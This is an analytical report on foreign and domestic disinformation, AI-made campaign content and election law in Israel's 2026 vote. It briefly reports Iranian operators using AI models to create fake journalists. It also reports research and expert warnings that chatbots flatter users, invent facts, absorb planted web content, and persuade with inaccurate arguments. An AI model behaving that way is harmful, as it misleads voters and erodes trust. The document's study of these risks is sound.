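Careful outside researchers often say only that a network is "linked to" a country, because they work mostly from public traces that somebody could copy, buy or fake, and they risk calling a real Israeli an enemy agent. Citizen Lab faced this problem in 2019 with Endless Mayfly, a network that imitated real news websites and spread falsehoods about Saudi Arabia, the United States and Israel. Citizen Lab called the network "Iran-aligned", according to the announcement of the findings by the University of Toronto's Munk School, where the lab is based. The term means that the content served Iran's interests, but leaves open who directed the network.

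### Earlier operations aimed at Israelis

The suspicion about election day is plausible because investigators had found many similar accounts before it. Most of the cases below come from FakeReporter.

| Case | Content | Attribution | Known reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook fan group for the lawmaker Naama Lazimi, 2025 | Inflammatory posts for Lazimi's supporters | An Iranian operator | Thousands of Israeli members |
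| Arabic-language network, December 2025 | Divisive posts from invented organisations | Suspected Iranian | Real politicians, media and civic groups passed it on |
| Ceausescu picture, 2026 | A death wish for Netanyahu and his wife | Account "appeared to be linked" to an Iranian operation | Netanyahu's supporters shared it widely |
| "Rebecca Elia", 2026 | Attacks on Netanyahu and the government | Foreign network | Hundreds of likes and shares per post |
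| "Miriam Kozak", 2026 | Inflammatory posts on X | Foreign, possibly Iranian | Over 20,000 followers, millions of views |
| Election-day network, October 2026 | — | Linked to Iran | — |

Lazimi, of the left-wing party The Democrats, was suspicious of the fan group and reported it to FakeReporter, whose investigators concluded that an Iranian posing as an Israeli had created and was running it. Lazimi then asked Meta, Facebook's owner, several times to remove the group, and alerted Israel's National Cyber Directorate. The group was still online when FakeReporter wrote to every member of the Knesset in late 2025, according to Ynetnews' *Foreign-run social media 'sleeper cells' trying to sway upcoming elections, watchdog warns*.

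The letter called such pages "sleeper cells". Their operators first build an audience with ordinary political posts, then wait for a signal to start spreading disinformation at a critical moment. A network that became active on election day would fit this prediction. To confirm it, investigators would need to show that the network's accounts changed what they posted that day, rather than being equally inflammatory all year.

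Reports on the Lazimi case differ in how firmly they blame Iran. Gutarzon (2026), in *מיליונים נחשפו לתכנים המסיתים שלה* ("Millions saw her inflammatory posts"), reported for the Israeli site mako that the fake persona "Miriam Kozak" had run a Facebook group in support of Lazimi and filled it with AI-generated material. The 2025 warning attributed what was probably the same group to an Iranian operator, but Gutarzon describes the persona as foreign and only possibly Iranian. Either FakeReporter had become less certain or one of the two articles is imprecise. X removed the Kozak account in mid-October, after FakeReporter asked it to.

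A later press report stated the Ceausescu picture's link to Iran more firmly than an earlier one did. The picture showed Netanyahu and his wife, Sara, surrounded by menacing soldiers, with a caption wishing on them the fate of Romania's dictator and his wife, whom soldiers shot in 1989. AFP's August story, carried by Al-Monitor, reported that in FakeReporter's view the account "appeared to be linked" to an Iranian operation. A month later, the Jerusalem Post analysis of disinformation in Hebrew left out that qualification and reported that FakeReporter had linked it to one.

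Iranian operators have also targeted Israel's Arab citizens. FDD's *Iranian Influence Operation Targeting Israeli Arabs Exposed* (2025), a brief from a hawkish Washington think tank, describes the Arabic-language network that FakeReporter uncovered in December 2025. The network's invented organisations persuaded real politicians, journalists and activists to pass on its messages without knowing where they came from. A check only for fake followers would have missed this part of the operation, because real people were spreading the messages.

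Feuer (2026), in *Fake Israelis, real danger*, reports having 45 Facebook friends in common with "Rebecca Elia", including journalists and academics. Elia supposedly went to a Tel Aviv high school, loved soccer and hated Netanyahu. People who distrust strangers online may still trust one whom 45 of their acquaintances seem to know.

FakeReporter's possible political slant also matters here. Lazimi's fan group, Elia and the violent Ceausescu picture all appeared to come from Netanyahu's opponents, so FakeReporter doesn't only expose fakes that embarrass the right. But Netanyahu's supporters had been sharing the Ceausescu picture as proof of incitement against him, and blaming Iran for it clears the Israeli left of responsibility.

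### Did Iran want one side to win?

A report by the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a think tank in Tel Aviv, suggests that most foreign activity used the heated weeks before the election to push an older campaign rather than to try to change the result. Five days before the vote, Gutarzon summarised the report's account of three foreign efforts in Israel: Iran's, a network called Isnad, and Doppelgänger, a Russian operation known for fake news websites. In the researchers' view, the main aim of most of the activity was to wear down trust in institutions, the vote and fellow citizens, and changing votes was at most a secondary aim.

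The networks posted about ultra-Orthodox conscription, the place of religion in the state and who was to blame for 7 October. They sometimes contradicted themselves because they were addressing different audiences. Danny Citrinowicz, a co-author, had made a similar argument in Israel Hayom (2026), adding that dozens of people in dedicated units of Iran's Revolutionary Guards work only on influence operations, in Israel and elsewhere.

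That explanation fits well with the mixture of fake leftists, fake rightists and fake Arab organisations. But it is hard to disprove, because almost any angry post about Israeli politics could count as an attempt to divide Israelis. The INSS report doesn't independently confirm FakeReporter's work, because it used FakeReporter's documentation, along with its own monitoring of Isnad and research by the companies Golden Owl, Alethea and ClearSky.

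The INSS found no evidence that the three efforts coordinated in Israel. Fake Israeli profiles are also not necessarily Iranian. *The ISNAD Campaign in the Israel–Iran War* (Siman-Tov, 2025) describes Isnad as a campaign aligned with the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, that uses fake Israeli profiles to help Hamas. Ynetnews' *Iran's propaganda machine is already operating inside Israel* reports that real people in Arab countries run Isnad's accounts. A test for bots could therefore miss these accounts, and evidence that they are foreign could be mistaken for evidence that they are Iranian.

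### What agencies and companies said

Israeli officials had warned about Iran for months. In July, Shin Bet head David Zini told a Knesset subcommittee in a classified briefing that influence operations had begun, according to JNS's *How Tehran is preparing to influence Israel's elections*. The State Comptroller of Israel (2026), who audits the government, found a growing number of foreign attempts to influence Israelis and named Iran as the main source. Feuer, citing the comptroller's report, describes one case in which Iran and the Lebanese group Hezbollah sent Israelis about 5 million text messages in September 2024 ordering them into shelters.

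The statements closest to the vote were vaguer. On 22 October the Shin Bet announced that it had worked with the state prosecutors' cyber department and the Central Elections Committee to remove several accounts. It described a foreign campaign to sow division and weaken national resolve. Rad (2026) noted in *Iran-Linked Accounts Pose as Israelis Before Vote, Researchers Say* that the agency named no country, although the researchers in the article pointed to Iran. According to Arutz Sheva, the agency didn't give the number of accounts either. Agencies often withhold such details to protect their sources, but without them the announcement can't support a claim about Iran in particular.

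Three days later, the police removed more accounts from X, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Police remove X accounts involved in attempting to influence election*. Neither removal can be matched to the network FakeReporter described the following week.

Meta, X and the National Cyber Directorate, which have some of the best data, have issued no known public finding about Iranian activity around this election. That isn't evidence that there was none. According to The Jerusalem Post, OpenAI reported in October that Iranian operators had used its models to create fake journalists, and had sent stories against Israel and the United States to media around the world under their names. OpenAI concluded that AI had helped such operators to work faster and write more fluently. Its finding shows that Iranian operators were using these tools in the same period, but it concerned foreign newsrooms,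 not Israeli voters.

Iran is not known to have officially denied involvement, and the closest thing to an admission came from anonymous Iranian officials. The British newspaper The Telegraph quoted them on 29 October describing plans to recruit agents and set up cyber teams that could get into election systems, according to The Yeshiva World's *Iran Reportedly Targeted Israeli Elections With Cyber Operations*. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran targeted Israeli election, US midterms with cyber, recruitment plans*, the motive was that a long stalemate in Israel would give Iran time to rebuild its damaged military.

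Anonymous officials may exaggerate what their side can do. Walla noted that the report contained no evidence of any effect on the result. Because the ballots are paper, a hacker could disrupt the publication of results more easily than change the votes. The officials' claims about recruitment and hacking would not confirm a network of social media accounts.

### Foreign and domestic reach

The domestic fakes on FakeReporter's list almost certainly reached more people on election day than the Iran-linked network did. If FakeReporter's total includes the network, then the network, the truck story, the Druze story and the Bibas item together drew at most about 800,000 views. If the total excludes the network, the network's reach is unknown.

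The "Miriam Kozak" account allows a rough comparison of reach. Its posts drew millions of views over the life of the account, while the Sakhnin picture passed 2 million in about a day. If Kozak's posts had collected 3 million views over a year, they would have averaged about 8,000 a day. The account had over 20,000 followers, about a sixth of the 123,000 on the Telegram channel that posted the truck story. But that channel is anonymous, so calling it domestic is an assumption.

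Views of foreign posts are also hard to separate from views of domestic ones. An Iranian operator may have supplied the Ceausescu picture, but Netanyahu's supporters gave it much of its audience. Ynetnews reported a 160% increase in activity by networks linked to Iran and Hamas during the 2026 war, and found that Israeli influencers and media figures had unknowingly shared some of their posts. The percentage measures growth in activity, and a small network can more than double its output without reaching many people.

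Before the vote, 49.4% of Israelis expected foreign interference and 56.5% expected domestic actors to try to influence the result improperly, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Ensuring the Integrity of the 2026 Elections*. If the INSS is right that Iran mainly wants Israelis to distrust one another, Iran could benefit from exaggerated claims about its reach as well as from its own posts. People who think Iranian accounts are everywhere may start to dismiss real Israelis who disagree with them.

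## Was this the first "AI election"?

Israel's 2026 vote was the country's first national election since AI text and image generators became widely available. It wasn't the world's first "AI election", because politicians elsewhere had campaigned with such tools since 2023 and journalists had already given those elections that label.

On the day of the vote, Kennedy (2026) reported in *Inside the world's first 'AI election'*, for the British broadcaster Channel 4 News, that people were using that label, but didn't say who. Most other uses of the label were about Israel alone. Einhorn's review in Globes had a headline saying that "the first AI election" was over. The Israel Democracy Institute, a Jerusalem think tank, titled an op-ed *Israel's First Elections in the Age of AI*. Ten months before the vote, Jewish Insider's *Experts raise red flags over AI's potential to disrupt Israel's next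 election* (2025) gave the reason, which was that this would be the first Israeli campaign in which anyone could easily generate images, video and text.

People also meant different things by an "AI election". Kennedy and Einhorn wrote mainly about pictures and videos that parties made with AI. FakeReporter had warned about networks of fake accounts that AI helps to run. CTech used the heading "AI elections" for a story about voters asking AI to help them choose.

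### How much campaign material used AI?

The best figures come from "This is AI", the Open University project led by Anat Ben-David. It followed the accounts of parties and politicians on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. Calcalist's *1,097 AI posts and counting* describes how the project decided whether a post used AI:

1. It checked whether the politician had declared the use of AI, as the Central Elections Committee requires for some material.
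2. It checked whether the platform had labelled the post as AI-generated.
3. It looked for a watermark from the tool that made the content.
4. If it found none of these, it ran detection software, and a human team reviewed the findings.

The first three signs are fairly reliable, since a politician has little reason to falsely admit to using AI. The fourth step is weaker because reviewers can reject false alarms, but if they only look at posts that the software flagged, they will miss whatever the software missed.

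The project counted any post with an AI component, however small. It included one of Netanyahu's Instagram videos because the threatening graphics were made with AI, although the interview clips were genuine. "Most of it is produced as hybrid media", Ben-David told Calcalist. The totals therefore measure how often politicians used AI, not how often they tried to deceive people.

In the first weeks of the count, which began on 28 July, politicians and parties published 8,611 posts, and 1,097 of them (12.7%) used AI. The daily number of AI posts rose from nine on the first day to a peak of 138 on a Friday in August, nearly a fifth of that day's posts. About three quarters of the AI posts were videos.

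Likud accounted for 773 of the 1,097, or 70%. The Democrats came second with 56 and Yisrael Beiteinu third with 55. Four Likud politicians, Ariel Kallner, Hanoch Milwidsky, Dudi Amsalem and Avihai Boaron, together posted half of their party's total. Calcalist partly attributes this to Likud's coming primaries, in which candidates with small budgets were competing for places on the party's list. Much of the early AI material may therefore have been aimed at Likud members rather than the general public.

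By election day the project had analysed more than 50,000 posts, and almost 15% used AI. Likud used it in just under a third of its posts, and Netanyahu used it in more than a quarter of his, up from 16% in August. Overall, the share rose modestly. If both counts began on 28 July, about 15.5% of posts published after the August count used AI, compared with 12.7% before it.

Kennedy said the 15% were posts containing deepfakes, which is almost certainly wrong. Fifteen percent of 50,000 is about 7,500 posts. Einhorn, who wrote a weekly column for Globes with the project, put October's three-day peak at 35 deepfakes a day. Even at that rate, the total for all 13 weeks would be only about 3,200. Most of the 7,500 posts probably used AI in milder ways, such as to generate backgrounds and graphics.

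In a weekly column on 5 October, Einhorn reported that politicians had kept promoting themselves with AI through the autumn holidays, when Israeli politics usually slows down. The day before the vote, Einhorn wrote that deepfakes were at their peak, so the record of 35 may not have lasted.

### What did the AI posts look like?

On 25 October, two days before the vote, Netanyahu posted on Instagram an AI-generated picture of a mushroom cloud over a crowded city. He didn't name the city, but it appeared to be Tel Aviv. In the accompanying text, he warned of "existential danger" from Iran and asked Israelis to put their disputes aside and think only about "ending the work in Iran". Yair Golan, the leader of the Democrats, wrote that Netanyahu should "be kept away from social media", and Gadi Eisenkot accused him of using lies and fear as he did in every campaign, The Jerusalem Post reported.

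The picture was meant to make a possible future feel real, and nobody in Israel could have mistaken it for news. A poster artist could have achieved the same effect decades ago with more time and money. The fake queue in Sakhnin was a different use of the technology because it looked like evidence of something happening that day.

A video from Bezalel Smotrich's Religious Zionist Party falls between the two. It used AI to show Eisenkot in political alliances that never existed, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Political Video Sparks Election Misinformation Dispute in Israel* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. In June, Eisenkot's party asked the Central Elections Committee to have it removed. Politicians negotiate alliances, often in private, so a viewer could believe this scene more easily than one of a nuclear explosion.

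Many of the best-known AI attacks claimed that Eisenkot would depend on Arab parties, including Likud's July video, in which many viewers saw his dead son. Kennedy describes two others. In one, Eisenkot carries a baby with the face of Mansour Abbas, the leader of Ra'am. In the other, which was popular, Eisenkot is a Grand Theft Auto character who steals votes from right-wing politicians and delivers them to Arab ones. Earlier in the campaign, AI videos had also linked Naftali Bennett to Arab parties. Bennett filed a police report over a doctored image on Likud's X account, according to The Forward, an American Jewish news outlet. This line of attack dates back at least to Netanyahu's 2015 warning about Arab voters, but AI let campaigns keep illustrating it at little expense.

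The most deceptive material may have come from outside the parties' own accounts. FakeReporter documented a deepfake video in which Ehud Yaari, a veteran Middle East commentator on Channel 12, a rival of Channel 14, appeared to praise Netanyahu. Praise from a well-known journalist on that channel would carry more weight than praise from a Likud politician. Blizovsky reported that copies of the video drew more than 250,000 views, 7,000 likes and 2,000 shares. FakeReporter said many commenters treated it as real.

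Those comments are better evidence of deception than a view count because they show that some people believed the video. But they can't show how many did, since people who recognised the fake may have scrolled past without commenting.

### Did AI posts get more attention?

The evidence seems to conflict on whether AI-generated posts drew a bigger response. Ifigenia Moutzi, a researcher of online disinformation, analysed election posts from the start of October for Channel 4 News and found that AI-generated ones got nearly three times as many likes as others. But Einhorn's review for Globes found that the parties that posted the most AI material did not always get the biggest response.

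Both claims can be true, because Moutzi compared posts and Einhorn compared parties. A party that publishes a hundred unpopular AI videos will rank high in AI use and low in likes.

Moutzi's result also doesn't prove that AI made the posts more popular. Suppose a famous politician gets 3,000 likes on every post and an obscure one gets 300, whether or not they use AI. Each publishes 100 posts, but the famous one uses AI in 50 and the obscure one in 10. The AI posts would average 2,550 likes and the others about 1,260, even though AI didn't affect either politician's likes.

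These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Netanyahu has a very large following and used AI more than the average politician did. But Kallner and other less famous Likud politicians also used it heavily, which would lower the average for AI posts. Most AI items were also videos, which may do better than text whether or not they are made with AI. A fair test would compare AI and ordinary videos from the same account in the same week.

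### Were automated accounts new?

Israeli campaigns used automation before today's AI. In the two elections of 2019, Netanyahu's campaign ran a chatbot on Facebook Messenger. *Dark Cycles*, a journal article by Ben-David and Elinor Carmi, describes it as a tool for propaganda out of regulators' sight. The bot first established a connection with a user and collected data. It then used repeated messages and choices designed to steer the user to shape their views. Facebook suspended it for a day that September after a message about Arabs who "want to destroy us all".

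Ben-David wrote about the subject again in The Seventh Eye after reports that Likud planned an AI chatbot for its new campaign. The 2019 bot led people through prepared messages, but a language model can answer whatever a voter asks and adapt its reply to what the voter has already revealed. It is unclear whether Likud launched the new chatbot or how many people used it.

Earlier elections had fake accounts too, but AI made them easier to create and run. In its letter to Knesset members, FakeReporter contrasted the new foreign networks with the "primitive bots" of past elections, Ynetnews reported. The Knesset's research centre warned in July that AI models could easily produce thousands of fake accounts and false stories tailored to their readers. Kahan, who covered that study for ynet, wrote that campaigns abroad had already used cloned voices, deepfakes and smart bots.

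The clearest domestic example is the network of more than 100 fake Instagram profiles that FakeReporter found supporting Itamar Ben-Gvir. The profiles also attacked Smotrich, whose party competed with Ben-Gvir's for many of the same voters. An Iranian operator would have less reason to care which of the two did better, so a domestic motive seems more likely.

FakeReporter's evidence shows coordination more clearly than automation. The AI-generated profile photographs show that somebody used an image generator to invent people, but not that software wrote or scheduled the posts. A few people with phones could run 100 profiles. Achiya Schatz, who runs FakeReporter, described a pro-Ben-Gvir network as automated, and it was probably the same one. Posts at every hour of the day, or replies that arrive faster than anyone could type them, would be stronger public evidence of automation.

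The finding also did not establish who was behind the profiles. An enthusiastic volunteer could have set up the network without telling Ben-Gvir. It is unknown how many real users followed the profiles, so the number of profiles is a poor measure of their audience.

Election officials were also worried about bots. Dean Livneh, the Committee's acting director-general, told a conference on 12 October that bots on social networks were repeating messages meant to make people think the election was rigged. "There hasn't been an election yet and it's already rigged", Livneh said, according to Ettinger. In that report he didn't say how many accounts were involved, so his warning is hard to compare with earlier elections.

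### Did voters ask chatbots whom to vote for?

Kennedy opened with the "alarming statistic" that a quarter of Israelis were considering or intending to use chatbots to decide their vote. The figure comes from a survey of 1,005 internet users aged 18 and over, which the polling company Geocartography Group conducted for the Israel Internet Association. The sample was designed to represent both Jewish and Arab Israelis, and the margin of error was about three percentage points, according to JNS's *Quarter of Israelis may use AI to decide how to vote*.

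The Jerusalem Post reported that 25% were considering using or intended to use AI tools "or another online service" to help them decide how to vote. Kennedy's summary and Ynetnews' *One in four Israelis may use AI to decide vote in election* both left out "or another online service", which could include an ordinary search engine or a quiz that matches people's opinions with party platforms. People who said they were considering it may also never have done it.

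Surveys in other countries covered similar behaviour. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed British voters in the four days after the July 2024 general election. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a poll by the American firm Change Research. The Pew Research Center surveyed Americans in October 2026, and Lee (2026) summarised its results for the Korean site Prism Agenda.

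| Survey | People asked | Behaviour | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK, July 2024 | 2,499 eligible voters | Had used a chatbot for political information relevant to their vote | 13% |
| US, May 2026 | 1,892 registered voters | Planned to seek political information from chatbots | 15% |
| US, October 2026 | 5,273 adults | Looked to chatbots for information on that year's elections | 8% |
| Israel, before the 2026 vote | 1,005 adult internet users | Considering or intending to use AI or another online service to help decide | 25% |

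The two American polls suggest that more people plan to consult a chatbot than actually do, although different pollsters surveyed different groups. If Israelis followed through at the same rate, about 13% would have used AI or another online service, roughly the British figure for chatbots alone two years earlier. This estimate is rough, but it makes the Israeli number look less like a change from earlier elections.

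Looking up information is also different from asking for a recommendation. Of the 8% of Americans who turned to chatbots, 71% used them to check something they had seen elsewhere, while 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to make their decision. An Israeli who doubted the Sakhnin picture might also have used a chatbot to check it.

Livneh told people not to consult AI about their vote. He argued that a chatbot gives different, sometimes biased, answers to different user profiles because it searches the internet without distinguishing true claims from false ones. Two days before the vote, *בחירות 2026* ("Election 2026"; Taussig, 2026), published in The Seventh Eye, collected similar warnings from experts that chatbots can invent things, are open to manipulation and tend to please the user. The Internet Association's advice was less strict. It suggested asking a chatbot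 to compare the parties' positions on an issue, with a source for every claim, and then checking the sources.

The study by Luettgau and colleagues, published in PNAS Nexus on 6 October 2026, gives some reason to prefer the softer advice. In the first experiment, 1,147 people in Britain rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of these topics with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and rated the statements again.

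People who used chatbots and people who used search improved by almost the same amount at telling true statements from false ones. In the researchers' statistical model, doing research improved this ability by 0.26, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02. The plausible range for that difference was −0.09 to 0.13, so chatbots could have been somewhat better or worse than search, but probably not by more than half of the total gain. People with chatbots finished faster, in about 18 minutes on average compared with 20.

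A second experiment, with 1,711 people, tested the fear that chatbots flatter their users. The researchers told GPT-4o either to support the user's existing opinion or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction made people's factual beliefs noticeably less accurate than a conversation with the ordinary version did.

These results don't fully answer Livneh, because the participants were researching factual claims, not asking whom to vote for. The experiments took place in one country, used short sessions and didn't measure anyone's vote. The chatbots tested were also old by late 2026. Newer ones usually search the web, which gives them current information but also exposes them to planted content. Correct facts may not be enough for an Israeli voter, who has to choose among many parties and guess which coalition each would join.

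Chatbots set up to persuade can also change opinions. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) describes experiments, published in Science, in which arguments packed with information were the most convincing. The most persuasive arguments also tended to be the least accurate. This is more worrying with a party's own chatbot than with a general one that a voter asks to compare manifestos.

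### Earlier "AI elections"

In November 2023, The New York Times asked in a headline whether Argentina's election was the first AI election. The campaigns of Sergio Massa and Javier Milei, or their supporters, had posted many AI-generated pictures on social media that glorified one candidate and mocked the other. The Israeli posts with the baby and the video game closely resemble that material.

The label came back in 2024, when more than seventy countries were due to vote. Tel Aviv University's *Designing AI for Democracy* notes that the World Economic Forum called false information the biggest short-term threat to democratic stability, and that technology companies announced a joint accord against deceptive AI. That January, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a cloned version of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The call was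 a more direct attack on voting than any known item on FakeReporter's list.

Voters were already consulting chatbots by then, as the British survey shows. The Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* tested ChatGPT and Perplexity on topics such as the voter registration deadline.

The American midterms, held a week after Israel's election, were widely billed as the first real test of AI as an electoral issue, according to Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) in *Inside AI's election news diet*. The label referred partly to a political dispute about AI itself, since data centres had become a campaign issue in many places. Campaigns also used AI. By early September the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found at least 164 advertisements made or improved with AI, at an estimated cost of nearly $80 million, Blizovsky reported.

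The claim that this was Israel's first AI election is much stronger, because the previous Knesset election was held on 1 November 2022, 29 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Image generators already existed, but few campaigns had learned to use them. Ben-David worded the claim carefully, saying this was the first election in Israel in which people had used AI "in this way".

Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler of the Israel Democracy Institute told All Israel News that Israelis were facing their first election in which people could no longer tell real pictures and footage from AI-made ones. Gal Yavetz, a researcher at Bar-Ilan University, disagreed in a July interview with the Israeli outlet Arutz Sheva, *בחירות בעידן הבינה המלאכותית* ("Elections in the age of AI"). He thought most of the public was already resistant to AI messages but that telling real from fake would become hard within two years.

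The campaign gave each of them some support. Many people apparently believed the Yaari video, while the Joint List called Netanyahu's crowd picture a fake within hours. The worst predictions didn't come true in any documented case. The Israel Democracy Institute's op-ed had asked readers to imagine a friend's cloned voice warning of violence at polling stations, or a fake video of the Committee's chair postponing the vote. Nothing like that is known to have spread widely on election day.

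Israel may still have set a record for the amount of AI in a national campaign. This is plausible because its governing party used AI in nearly a third of its posts, which is unusual. But the Open University project counted politicians' social media posts, while the Wesleyan researchers counted advertisements, so their totals can't be compared. To find out, somebody would have to apply the Israeli project's rules to another country's parties.

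## What rules applied, and were they enforced?

Netanyahu probably had a legal duty to label the AI-generated picture of crowds in Sakhnin, and he apparently didn't label it. Justice Noam Sohlberg, the chair of the Central Elections Committee, had enforced election law against fake and AI-generated campaign material several times in 2026. But the cases with known dates took days or weeks, and a ruling on election day would have had to come within hours.

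### The law and the labels

Israel's main law on campaigning is the Elections (Propaganda Methods) Law of 1959. "Propaganda" here is the ordinary legal word for campaigning, honest or not. Several older sections of the law can apply to AI material:

- Section 13 prohibits campaigning that unfairly interferes with another party's campaign.
- Section 2A prohibits using a public body's property in a campaign, including intangible property such as the army's uniforms.
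- Section 2A1, which the Knesset added in 2022, prohibits anonymous election advertisements in the 90 days before a vote and on the day itself. It covers advertisements by candidates, parties and people acting for them, and paid advertisements by anyone.

In the summer of 2026 the Knesset added a duty, in section 2A2, to label AI material. Israel National News reported that campaign material created or substantially edited by digital means must carry a clear and prominent notice that it was not captured in reality. The duty ends one year after election day.

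Under the bill, content needed a label if software had created or materially changed it and it showed a person, place, event, document or object in a way that people could take for a genuine recording. An editorial in The Jerusalem Post described the final rules in similar terms. A realistic picture of a queue made with such software would therefore need a label, but an obvious cartoon wouldn't. Netanyahu's picture of a nuclear explosion may not have needed one either, since nobody would have taken it for news.

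The Committee published detailed rules on 26 July. *Israel Issues Deepfake Disclosure Rules for Election Campaign Publications* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026), a summary for an Israeli law firm, lists the requirements.

| Material | Notice |
| --- | --- |
| Print and pictures | Letters at least 5% of the content's height or 10 points, whichever is larger |
| Video | On screen throughout, with letters at least 5% of the screen's height or width, whichever is larger |
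| Audio only | Read out at the beginning and end, at about the same speed and volume as the rest |

On an ordinary widescreen video (1,920 by 1,080 pixels), 5% of the width is 96 pixels, so the letters would be hard to miss. The notice must be in the same language as the content, on a plain background and in a contrasting colour. A campaign can also use one of two standard symbols, one for mostly or entirely artificial material and the other for altered material.

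Anyone who follows these instructions is presumed to have met the labelling duty. The other requirements still apply, so a correctly labelled video can break section 13 or section 2A.

### Who had to add a label?

Parties and candidates clearly had to label their AI material, but it is less clear whether broadcasters and private users did. The bill covered any "person who publishes" election propaganda, and the Israel Democracy Institute told the Knesset's constitution committee on 21 June that this was too broad. It could include news organisations, volunteers and people who shared a post without knowing that it was artificial. The wording might also miss a party that ordered a video and had somebody else publish it.

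The institute proposed using the 2022 definition of an election advertisement, which would limit the duty to candidates, parties, active campaign groups, people acting for them and anyone paying for publication. Eitan Ginzburg, an opposition lawmaker, used the same term in a private bill that also proposed tougher penalties. It is unclear whether the final law adopted the narrower definition.

The institute also objected that the law doesn't define "election propaganda", so the chair has to decide case by case. It said the bill's definition of digital means was so wide that it could include a document typed in Word.

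### From petition to order

A complaint under section 17B goes to the chair of the Central Elections Committee, who decides it alone. The Committee's *תב"כ 87/26* (2026), Sohlberg's ruling on an Eisenkot campaign video, shows most of the steps in this process.

1. The complainant writes to the other side and asks it to remove the material. Sohlberg dismissed an earlier petition by Naftali Bennett's party against Likud because the party hadn't done this.
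2. If the letter fails, the complainant petitions the chair for an injunction. The petition can name companies and private people as well as parties. In the Central Elections Committee's *תב"כ 9/24*, from 2021, Yair Lapid's party named Facebook Israel alongside the association that had posted a deepfake of Lapid. In the Central Elections Committee's *תב"כ 18/24*, the right-wing list Yamina named the advertising company Outbrain and an unidentified person over sponsored links in the Haaretz app.
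3. The petitioner can ask for an interim order, which takes the material down while the chair considers the case.
4. The other side responds.
5. The chair rules, and can order the loser to remove the material and pay costs.

A party can also challenge the chair in the Supreme Court. Four days before the March 2021 election, the court ruled on such a challenge from Netanyahu.

Breaking the propaganda law can also be a crime, but a prosecution would come far too late to help voters. In practice, the main sanction during a campaign is an order to delete content.

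A lawyer's letter is sometimes enough to get a video removed. In late July, Netanyahu's adviser Jonatan Urich posted an AI video in which Netanyahu and Donald Trump joked in Hebrew at Eisenkot's expense. Eisenkot's lawyers sent a warning, and Urich deleted the video the same day, The Jerusalem Post reported. This was much faster than any of the rulings below, but it depended on Urich deciding not to contest the warning.

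### Three rulings

| Material | Petitioner | Timeline | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likud's picture of Bennett and Lapid | Bennett's party | Ruling on 12 February | Removal; no correction |
| Religious Zionist Party's video of Eisenkot | Eisenkot's party | Posted 23 June, petition 26 June, ruling in July | Removal |
| Eisenkot's video with AI-generated soldiers | Likud | Posted 10 July, petition 21 July, ruling 6 August | Removal; 5,000 shekels in costs |

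The June petition concerned a video that Bezalel Smotrich posted on X. In it, an AI-generated Eisenkot shakes hands with Mahmoud Abbas, the president of the Palestinian Authority, and Mansour Abbas of Ra'am joins them. A Palestinian flag replaces an Israeli one, according to The Jerusalem Post. Sohlberg found that the realistic scenes could convince viewers of political ties that didn't exist. He ordered Smotrich and the party to delete the video from every platform they controlled.

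Smotrich's side argued that a caption disclosed that the video had been edited with AI. Sohlberg rejected this defence because the way Facebook displays posts meant users wouldn't reliably notice the caption, Israel National News reported. The rules the Committee published later that month solve this problem by requiring the notice to appear on the video itself.

Bennett's case was about a picture that falsely suggested that he and Lapid were cooperating with Arab parties. According to *Deepfake and Election Campaign Law*, an article by the Israeli law firm S. Horowitz, nobody had proved that the picture was made with AI, and it could have been made with ordinary editing software. Sohlberg decided that it broke section 13 either way, because it looked authentic. He found that it was nearly certain to deceive voters, but added that a clear notice that it didn't show reality might well have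 changed that.

Sohlberg refused to make Likud publish a correction. Bennett's side had waited a week before petitioning, and Sohlberg was concerned that a correction would revive the story and spread the message again. That concern was reasonable, but without a correction, people who had already seen the picture might never learn that it was fake. He also declined to create a labelling duty himself, leaving that to the Knesset, which did so within six months.

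The third ruling went against Eisenkot and did not concern deception. His video shows him walking and talking about his 41 years in the army while AI-generated soldiers fight, salute at a ceremony and knock on the door of a home to deliver bad news. Likud argued that the video used the army's intangible property. Eisenkot's party replied that it had gained no unfair advantage because anyone can use AI.

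Sohlberg accepted that everyone has equal access to AI, but wrote that section 2A has other purposes, including keeping the army out of politics. In his view, a party would be using the army's image whether it dressed actors in uniform or used computer-generated soldiers. He left open whether a brief or marginal appearance would also break the law.

Eisenkot's video was online for up to 27 days, 16 of them after Likud petitioned. Sohlberg refused an interim order because Likud had waited 11 days to petition and the case raised several legal questions. The 5,000 shekels in costs is a small sum for a national party.

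### Who should have labelled the crowd picture?

If FakeReporter was right that an image generator produced the whole Sakhnin picture, the picture met both conditions in the bill, because it was artificial and showed a place and an event that viewers could take for real.

Netanyahu is the easiest case because, as a candidate and party leader, he fits both the broad and the narrow definition of a publisher. He could argue that he was passing on news from Channel 14, not campaigning. But he was using Arab turnout that day as a reason to vote Likud, and the picture would be hard to separate from that appeal.

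His good faith might matter in a criminal case, but it would matter less for an order to label or delete the post, because such an order is meant to stop voters from being misled.

Channel 14's position is harder to judge. Under the narrow definition, it would not have had to label anything unless it was acting for a party or someone had paid it. Under the broad one, the chair would first have to decide whether its report was election propaganda or news. Israeli election judges have traditionally asked whether a broadcast's dominant effect is to persuade or to inform. A report of heavy turnout appears to be news, even if it helps one side. Newsrooms have a duty to check their pictures, but not under election law.

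Yinon Magal and the private users who shared the post would be in a similar position to the channel. It would be unrealistic to require each of them to test a picture that a television station and the prime minister had already published. Almog Cohen would have had a clearer duty if he was a candidate or acting for a party.

Section 13 fits the Sakhnin picture less well than the labelling duty does. Smotrich's video and Likud's picture of Bennett attributed words or alliances to named rivals, while the Sakhnin picture showed anonymous voters. The Joint List could have relied on its complaint that the picture might keep Arab voters at home, but Sohlberg would have had to accept less direct harm than in the earlier cases.

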